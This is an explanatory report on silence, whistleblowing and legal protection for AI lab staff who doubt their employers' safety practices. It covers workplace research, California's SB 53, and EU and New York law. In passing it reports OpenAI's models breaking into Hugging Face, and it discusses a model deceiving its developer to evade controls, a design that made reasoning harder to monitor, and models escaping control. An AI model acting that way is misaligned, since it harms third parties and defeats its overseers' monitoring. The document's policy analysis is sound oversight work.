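Aviation and nuclear power became safe partly by learning from accidents, as a defender of trial and error could point out, but their engineers already understood engines and reactors far better than anyone now understands the inside of a large AI model. Robinson's conclusion also doesn't depend on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view that a single failure could kill everyone, because a few attacks on hospitals would be reason enough to want more protection beforehand.

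OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could point to its costly recent decisions to cancel a model's release because of safety problems found in testing and to stop training its most advanced models. But staff may still have had less time to apply those practices, since Chen had told employees in July that the time between releases had fallen greatly.

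## What research on silence, mission fit and whistleblowing adds

David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he left OpenAI. Colleagues who thought the launch schedule was adequate published no similar essays, and neither did any who shared his worry about it but stayed. In all the cases since 2015, outsiders know most about the doubters who signed letters, resigned, gave interviews or lost their jobs, and very little about the rest.

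Public cases are therefore a poor guide to what happens to a typical doubter, and they can mislead in either direction. Suppose 100 employees of a lab have a serious doubt. Sixty take it to a manager, who satisfies 55 of them. The other five go to the press, and the company dismisses three. The remaining 40 expect to be dismissed if they speak up, so they say nothing. The company has dismissed 5% of the 60 who spoke up, but a newspaper reader sees only five critics and three dismissals, and may conclude that most people who speak up lose their jobs. The reader would see the same five cases whether or not the silent 40 were right. If they were right, 43 of the 100 would have lost their jobs had everyone spoken up.

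Research on other workplaces can fill in some of what is missing.

### What employees don't tell their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about what they kept from their superiors. The employees were part-time MBA students at a large urban university, and 30% worked in finance. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

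People most often kept quiet about the competence of a boss or colleague, which 37.5% mentioned. They also kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked (35%), disagreement with its policies or decisions (22.5%), and ethics or fairness (20%). Most gave more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience, seniority or time in the job | 32.5% |
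| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

The order means little, since 30% is 12 people and 22.5% is nine. It matters more that so many of the reasons were social. Milliken and her colleagues suggested that once people call someone a troublemaker, they hear her next question as more trouble, leave her out of discussions and cooperate less, so her work and eventually her career suffer. This can happen without any manager deciding to punish her. A researcher who needs colleagues to share code or review experiments is exposed to this even if she could easily find another job.

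Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. They stayed silent even though they knew others shared their concern, whereas in the usual account of preference falsification, each doubter may think they are alone. This suggests that making private worries common knowledge, as some signatories of the July 2026 letter hoped to do, may not be enough to get people to speak up.

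Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. The 82% figure is roughly what Milliken and her colleagues found among MBA students 23 years earlier. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs, and a concern about accuracy could be as minor as a wrong number in a sales presentation. The respondents' reasons are more distinctive, as 42% feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40% feared losing equity.

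Even employees who answer questions may hide their doubts. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026) describes a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantial concern. Employees also softened what they said aloud, so the interviews may have missed some concerns. A lab that measures trust in its leaders by asking for a score out of five could easily miss such concerns too.

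Elizabeth Morrison, who co-wrote the 2003 interview study, later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that feeling powerless is a key reason employees stay silent, though it matters less when their boss is open-minded. By that reasoning, a researcher whom three rival labs want to hire should speak more freely than most employees, while a new recruit in operations probably wouldn't.

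### Does belief make people work harder?

Labs that hire for conviction presumably expect it to improve the work. This is hard to check in an ordinary company, because people choose their employers and believers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. Weeks before the experiment, they asked potential participants which organisations they preferred. Some participants then worked for a political candidate they supported, and others for the candidate they opposed. Some received only a base wage, while others were also paid according to how much they produced.

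People working for their own side's candidate produced 72% more than those working for the opposing candidate. Performance pay raised output by 13% in the first group and by 86% in the second. The table shows what these percentages imply if all the groups were the same size, with the output of someone working for the opposing candidate on a base wage set at 100.

| | Base wage only | With performance pay |
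|---|---|---|
| Working for the candidate they oppose | 100 | 186 |
| Working for the candidate they support | 231 | 261 |

On a base wage, believers produced more than twice as much as workers assigned to the opposition, but with performance pay their lead shrank to about 40%. IZA, the economics institute that published the paper, concluded that workers assigned to the opposition could be "bought".

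A well-paid doubter may therefore work nearly as hard as a believer, and a manager who looks only at output would not notice the doubt. But equity in a company of thousands is a much weaker incentive than a payment for each finished task, because one engineer's effort hardly affects the share price. Equity gives her more reason to stay than to work hard. Most doubters at a lab also do not oppose its mission the way a voter opposes a rival candidate, so their work would probably suffer less than it did in the experiment.

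Results from other experiments differ on whether a mission motivates people who did not choose it. In the field experiment *Do agents care for the mission of their job?*, a socially useful mission by itself motivated only a small group, while people who chose the mission-oriented job performed much better. In the laboratory experiments of *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, people worked harder when their effort earned money for a charity, even one someone else had picked. Employers who did not themselves care about the mission exploited this motivation. Lab staff chose their employers, so on either result the mission should affect how hard they work.

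The finding most relevant to staff who doubt the mission comes from *What drives motivated agents*, an experiment that separated working for the right cause from working for someone who shares it. Participants cared mostly about working for someone who shared their cause. If lab staff are similar, an engineer who still thinks AI is dangerous could lose much of her motivation once she stops believing that her chief executive agrees.

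### When an employer breaks a promise to a cause

Management researchers use the term "psychological contract" for what an employee believes she and her employer owe each other, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It usually covers things like pay, security and loyalty. Thompson and Bunderson, in *Violations of principle* (2003), argued that it can also include "ideological currency", meaning the employer's commitment to a cause. That commitment benefits a third party, so an employee can feel betrayed by a company that has treated her very well.

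Some OpenAI staff thought the company had broken both kinds of promise. When it threatened former employees' vested equity, it put their pay at risk, and it could fix this by promising to leave the equity alone. When the Superalignment team did not get the computing power OpenAI had pledged, everyone the research was supposed to protect stood to lose, and a larger bonus for Jan Leike would not have made up for that.

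Thompson and Bunderson offered a theory without data, but later research gives it some support. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, found that whether an employer had kept its ideological promises helped explain how much the managers felt they owed it, even after accounting for its other promises. Bunderson's earlier study of doctors, *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, suggested that their reaction to a broken obligation depends on whether it was professional or administrative. A doctor might therefore react differently if her hospital cut her administrative support than if it interfered with how she treats patients. These studies don't establish which kind of broken promise makes people go public.

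In a study of burnout, Jones and Griep (2018) note that people who find their work meaningful will make personal sacrifices to protect its aims. An employee who believes in the mission but is worn out by such sacrifices might write a farewell letter much like Mrinank Sharma's without having lost faith in the leaders.

### Who reports wrongdoing, and who suffers for it

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they actually did. The circumstances of a case also seemed to predict retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did.

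K-State Libraries' *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes the view that older, longer-serving and more senior employees were more likely to have "the commitment and power" to speak up rather than leave. Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, fit none of that description. But he was also leaving the industry, and he reported no wrongdoing.

People's predictions about whether they would report wrongdoing deserve some suspicion. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) points out that researchers had worried for decades that hypothetical questions and student samples do not predict real whistleblowing, but had done little to test this since the 2005 meta-analysis. If 90% of a lab's staff say they would report a skipped safety test, the lab should not expect 90% of them to do so.

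*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their median age was 44. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money played a part in 27% of cases. Half first reported inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. Similarly, Leike wrote to OpenAI's directors a year before he criticised the company publicly.

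Organisations retaliated in 17 of the 30 cases (57%), or 20 (67%) if the three unclear cases are counted. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers, and four people received death threats.

A lab employee cannot use these figures to estimate her own chance of retaliation. Beri and Baker chose their cases at random, but from lists of well-known whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. A brutal dismissal can make a case famous, so the lists may overrepresent retaliation. Anonymous reporting is almost certainly more common than the 13% found in the sample.

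Retaliation is hard to count even when a case is public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job after opposing a product launch, and observes that almost nobody can prove that the company was retaliating. Researchers who count only proven cases will miss some retaliation, but counting every allegation would include some justified dismissals.

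### What anyone has measured inside the labs

Much of what outsiders know about whether lab staff trust their employers' reporting systems comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better whistleblower protection. Its appeal *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the internal systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is very close to what Milliken and her colleagues heard. But "many" is imprecise, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing campaign are probably more worried than their colleagues.

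AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness, barriers to speaking up and ways of reporting concerns. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI checks they are genuine partly by asking about trivial details only insiders would know. AIWI has promised a report but will not compare companies. The lack of comparisons should make people more willing to answer, but readers won't learn whether OpenAI's staff trust their hotline more than Anthropic's staff trust theirs.

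For Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), AI labs listed the people and bodies that staff could report to, including managers, human resources, company lawyers, board members and regulators. The lists cannot show whether staff would use these channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also be responsible for the company's response to a complaint.

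Other evidence consists mostly of interviews and selected cases. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading labs. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognise, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test this. AIWI has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and big technology companies. One person's reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The collection shows that speaking up can work, but it leaves out people who stayed silent.

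Even a precise retention rate, the share of staff who stay, would not reveal much about belief in the mission. Two labs with 100 employees each might both keep 90 of them in a year, although one lost ten people at random and the other lost ten of its twelve sceptics. Doubters who are waiting for shares to vest would also count as retained. For OpenAI, the available counts cover only particular groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic with an interest in drawing attention to departures, estimated how many of its long-term risk staff had left. Business Insider, which had no such stake, counted departing executives.

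Anthropic has published a much larger survey of its staff's beliefs, but it covers what AI will be able to do, not whether the company is handling it well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic employees with US adults. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

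| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of their own job | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do. They also reasoned similarly about its effects, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The researchers attributed the gap to different experience of AI rather than different theories of the economy. That is plausible, because Anthropic's staff use the models constantly and may see improvements before the public does. But Anthropic also recruits people who expect AI to be transformative, and some who stopped expecting it may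 have left. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but Anthropic could do so by following the same people over time.

The respondents were about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce, and roughly 120 of them did not say they expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even at a company that selects for conviction, some staff seem to doubt how fast AI will advance. They could still believe in the mission, while a colleague who is certain about the discovery may distrust the company's executives. Anthropic would learn more about its doubters by asking whether staff think it would give up revenue for safety, and whether they would feel safe saying it wouldn't.

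### Where labs differ from other workplaces

The research on silence probably applies to labs fairly well, because people stay silent to keep their colleagues' goodwill, and highly paid people want that too. Findings about punishment may apply less well, because the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample mostly worked for very large organisations and most often reported fraud or safety violations. Many AI doubters object to something legal, which also affects how far the law protects them.

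Other job options help some doubters much more than others. Leike distrusted OpenAI's priorities and could move to Anthropic within two weeks. Someone who thinks no company should be racing to build superintelligence, as Coxon did, has no better frontier lab to join. Fear of blacklisting is also more reasonable with so few labs than it would be for an accountant with hundreds of possible employers.

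High pay can discourage someone from speaking up at first and make it easier later. A researcher who is two months from her first vesting date has a strong reason to wait, but after several years she may have saved enough that she no longer fears losing her job. A survey that reports only a staff-wide average would hide this difference. Breaking the results down by seniority and team would show it, but on a team of 25, like Superalignment, each person is 4% of the total. If the results showed that one member of such a team distrusted the leadership, the others would probably guess who.

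## Which safety information may leave a lab, and who is protected for carrying it

An employee who decides to speak up still has to choose what to disclose and whom to tell, and the law protects only some of those choices. Safety-relevant information comes in four kinds: test results, such as a model doing badly on safety; incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers; departures from the company's own safety rules, such as managers skipping a review they had promised; and the private judgement of experts. She may have only the last kind, if all she knows is that she and her most experienced colleagues expect things to go wrong. Outsiders can learn a little about each kind without her.

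### What outsiders can learn without an insider

Until recently, labs decided almost entirely for themselves what safety information to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, changed this somewhat. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models and probably now meet them too.

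| Kind of information | What outsiders can learn without an insider | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Summaries in system cards, and what outside evaluators publish | Full results, and most results for models the company uses only internally |
| Incidents | What the company or a victim discloses | Near misses, and details of the reports that officials receive |
| Departures from the company's safety rules | The rules, and any changes to them | Whether staff followed them |
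| Experts' private judgement | What the experts choose to say in public | Nearly everything else |

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of how it assessed the risk of a catastrophe and what it found. If it uses a model only internally, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, which the public cannot get through a records request. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft to publish these assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signatories of the July 2026 letter were worried mainly about models that labs use internally, which are the models the law tells the public least about.

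Some labs promise more than this. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that also covers its riskiest internal models. If a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out a lot, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an opinion of it. Individual reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there.

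Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, companies must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are also confidential, although from 2027 the office will send legislators an anonymized yearly summary. The definition is narrow and generally requires a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. This counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

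OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no one has reported any injuries or damage close to $1 billion. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the attack only if it fell under the exception for deception, and lawyers could probably argue that either way.

SB 53 has made a bigger difference to the safety rules themselves. A large developer must publish the rules it uses to manage catastrophic risk and follow them. If it changes them materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can compare the versions, but they can't see whether a testing team finished its work before a launch. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This helps, but a year is a long time when labs release models every few weeks.

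No law requires a company to publish what its experts privately think. Anthropic asks staff to criticise a draft of each risk report and passes their comments to the chief executive and the board, but it doesn't promise to publish the comments. The head of its alignment science team wrote on X that he saw no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is how outsiders learned his view.

### Good reasons for secrecy

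Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information confidential. A lab that describes a security hole before fixing it helps anyone who wants to steal its models. A full report on whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could show which steps the model explains well, and therefore what to ask it. If a lab discloses training methods that were expensive to develop, competitors could copy them for free.

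SB 53 allows companies to redact their published documents for these reasons, and also to protect national security or comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These reasons mostly justify withholding details, and rarely justify withholding a conclusion. A lab can say that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon without publishing what the model said. But sometimes the same fact is both a trade secret and a safety warning. The reported design of OpenAI's Astra apparently improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder to monitor. It's hard to explain the monitoring problem to a regulator without revealing something about the performance gain that a competitor would want to know.

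The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53. The trade-secrets argument has some merit against a right to go to the press, but much less against a right to go to officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the state attorney general must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets before sharing a report.

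### Whom SB 53 protects, and for saying what

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone in authority at work. SB 53 adds protection for people who report a danger that may be legal, but only if they are "covered employees", which it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

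It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property. A broad reading of the definition would therefore cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. A court may eventually have to decide. Contractors aren't covered on any reading, because legislators removed them from the bill, although labs often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also doesn't state whether people remain covered after they leave the company.

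Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection. "Illusion" seems a little strong, because safety researchers employed by a lab do have rights they didn't have in 2025, but it fairly describes the position of contractors doing the same work.

To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has broken SB 53's rules on publication and reporting or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can be wrong and still be protected if her belief was reasonable.

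The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list, such as give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI observed that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents. A huge cyberattack would not count either if a criminal used the model but directed the attack himself, because the model would be under human supervision.

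SB 53 also excludes dangers from the federal government's lawful activities, so it probably would not have helped Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the company's Pentagon contract, if he had reported his fears about military use of Gemini to the state.

A covered employee may take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warned that the term may not include members of Congress.

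### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. OpenAI's directors learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. For a doubter who thinks executives keep bad news from the board, the quarterly sharing may be the most useful part of the law.

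An employee may use SB 53's reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. A sincere employee with thin evidence could therefore use the channel as intended and have no protection under SB 53 if the company worked out who she was. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company to try to identify her, which may be easy if only a handful of people knew what she reported.

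If the company punishes an employee after she makes a report, she can sue. She must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, though it doesn't have to be the only reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

This rule would matter in a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for an alleged leak, after he had also sent the board a memo about weak security. If a court decided that such a memo was a protected report and had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone. A judge could demand the company's records to check this.

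A judge can also issue a temporary order before the case ends, and in deciding whether to do so must consider whether the company's behaviour is frightening other staff. The order stays in force during an appeal. For a researcher two months from receiving her first shares, an order that kept her in her job could be worth more than damages several years later.

The official penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. By contrast, a company that breaks SB 53's publication rules can pay up to $1 million. The lawsuit is therefore the main deterrent, and it depends on an employee willing to sue.

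### One test result and four people to tell

Suppose a researcher in California tests whether a large developer's models could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model gives expert-level help in 30 attempts out of 100. The company then says in a published summary that it found no meaningful ability of this kind. She believes managers played down the result because the launch was a week away.

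She is a covered employee under almost any reading of SB 53. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she can report a breach of the law, and she may also be able to report the danger itself. The company could reply that the summary was honest and reasonable, perhaps because the 30 answers contained mistakes that would have stopped a real attacker. If so, the company has broken no law, but she is still protected if she had good reason to believe it had.

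| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect her? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | The manager may have approved the summary |
| The state attorney general | Yes | The law doesn't guarantee that her name will stay secret |
| An outside evaluator | No, unless the evaluator is a federal authority | The company can treat it as a breach of confidentiality |
| A journalist | No | The law has no exception, even for imminent danger |

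If she tells her manager, the company can correct the summary quickly, which may be all she wants. The state can seek a penalty if she tells the attorney general. The public will probably still hear very little, because her report is confidential and the attorney general's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymous and combine many reports.

The evaluator is the most surprising case, because labs invite evaluators in to find this kind of problem. If talking to them is part of her job, her protection comes from the company's permission, not from SB 53. If she and the company later disagreed about how far that permission went, as OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 appear to, the statute would give her little help. It doesn't protect the evaluator's own staff.

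Her protection also depends on her job. A software engineer who found the same result and the same summary on a shared drive would probably not be a covered employee. She would still be protected if she reported the misleading statement to her manager or a government agency, because section 1102.5 covers every employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. It would not protect her for reporting the danger alone. A contractor could rely on neither law unless she persuaded a court that she was really an employee.

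### Europe, New York and Washington

The same researcher would have stronger legal protection in Paris. According to Longterm Wiki, the whistleblower protections in Article 87 of the EU's AI Act apply from August 2026. Article 87 extends the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders. It also covers whistleblowers' relatives, which would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

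EU law also sometimes protects people who go to the press. A researcher is protected if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. She is also protected if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone might destroy the evidence. This is close to the most ambitious principle in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. But the report must concern a possible breach of EU law, and many of the labs' safety staff work outside the EU, in California or London.

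New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in two ways. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the danger can be to a single person, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden it. There is no later report of Congress passing it.

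The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on financial whistleblowers, doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report a problem only inside the company and not to the SEC. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures for 2021, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who did so. That doesn't mean 95% of people who report internally face retaliation, and some of the imbalance is inevitable because an employer can't punish someone for a report it has never heard about. But it does mean that employees who show loyalty by reporting internally first often take a greater risk than those who go straight to the SEC.

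### What the companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google average scores between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 10. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. There are large differences behind these averages. OpenAI and Anthropic have published new policies since.

| Question | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind |
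|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety report? | The Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | The officer in charge of its safety policy, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer | It had not published a full policy by January 2026 |
| Does the board see it? | Only if Compliance or senior staff pass it on | Yes, in quarterly updates on every report, proven or not | Not clear |
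| What does the company promise about retaliation? | It forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | It will protect people who report | Full terms not public |
| Does the policy cover former staff? | Only in an appendix for the EU | The reporting process is for staff, but the limits on non-disparagement clauses also protect former employees | Future of Life Institute gave it top marks on a test that includes former staff |

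Anthropic's reporting process covers only failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is reckless cannot use the process to report that. If a complaint is about the officer in charge, at least one recipient must be a board member. If Anthropic confirms a serious safety problem, it must tell the whole board promptly, and it "may" tell the public.

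OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff report AI safety problems only as violations of laws or company policies. The 2026 version invites any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society, including gaps in testing and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". It also states that staff may go to regulators or Congress without warning the company.

But when Compliance receives such a concern, it has to check only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It doesn't have to judge the decision itself. A researcher who thinks well-informed executives are about to release a dangerous model could therefore be told, correctly, that those executives are dealing with it. OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but an organisation can also absorb dissent this way without changing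 anything.

In the same document, OpenAI lists leaking to the media and using unapproved ways of communicating as misconduct. The general policy makes no exception for safety, though the EU appendix describes when European law protects a public disclosure.

Google has a body through which its parent company's directors could hear about safety. Its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members from the parent company. It isn't clear whether staff complaints ever reach the council.

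Even a generous policy may not give an employee rights she can enforce. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that a company's promise usually doesn't limit this power unless the company expressly makes it binding. OpenAI's policy therefore lets nearly everyone raise nearly any concern but leaves the company to decide what happens next. SB 53 gives rights to only a few people, for a short list of dangers, but they can enforce those rights in court.

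### The campaign to publish the policies

No frontier lab had published its whistleblowing policy until October 2024, when OpenAI did so, and only after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories, among them former lab employees and legal scholars, began a campaign to get the other labs to publish theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies, because they contain procedures rather than trade secrets. This seems right, since the companies' reasons for keeping information about their models secret hardly apply to instructions for reporting a concern.

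The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its policy on safety-rule violations in December 2025. AIWI praised it as the first lab to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, although there was some pressure because SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by the end of January 2026.

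The campaign can claim some influence over the policies' contents. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its three-page 2024 policy, and found that the 13-page replacement at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it had already been working on the revision. The new policy still doesn't mention several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but employees deciding whether to trust the system can't tell from the policy.

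AIWI also wants labs to publish how many reports they receive, what they do about them, and how many of the people who reported have since left. No major lab does this regularly. Publishing such figures is fairly normal in other industries. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% did so.

A lab that received no safety reports in a year might be very safe, or its staff might be afraid to report problems. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a high number of reports need not reflect badly on a lab.

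### Why most doubt is outside the law

SB 53 would have done little to protect most of the people who have publicly doubted their labs since 2015, even if it had been in force the whole time. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities, Daniel Kokotajlo distrusted its leaders and Jacob Coxon objected to the AI race. All three were judging lawful conduct, and they announced their views to the public, which the statute doesn't list as a recipient of protected disclosures.

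A few of the things insiders knew would fit these protections much better. Microsoft departed from agreed rules when it tested GPT-4 in India without a required safety review. The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have had a protected complaint if the company had promised better monitoring in its published safety rules. SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety rules binding, so some broken promises become breaches of law that any employee can report, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

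There are respectable reasons for not extending legal protection to judgements. A court can compare a test result with a published summary and decide whether the summary was misleading, but it has no good way to decide whether the world is safer with Anthropic as a leading AI developer. If the law protected every sincere disagreement, any argument about strategy could end in a lawsuit. An official told that a lab was unwise would also have nothing to enforce. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless someone has broken the law.

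An expert's judgement may be the best evidence available about a danger that nobody has yet measured, and SB 53's wording might protect an employee who reports one. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, is responsible for assessing such risks at Anthropic. If he took this view to the attorney general, he could argue that he was reporting a substantial danger from his company's work. But the danger must also be "specific", and he pointed to no particular model or decision. No court has yet had to decide how specific an expert's fear must be.

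For now, people who want to express a judgement depend mostly on their contracts for protection. Anthropic, for example, has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. A promise like this protects an opinion better than any of these statutes does, but it leaves confidentiality agreements in force.

An opinion can have a large effect even when no documents accompany it. Two days after Coxon resigned, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a Semafor report that three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. According to the report, people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely prompted the bill.
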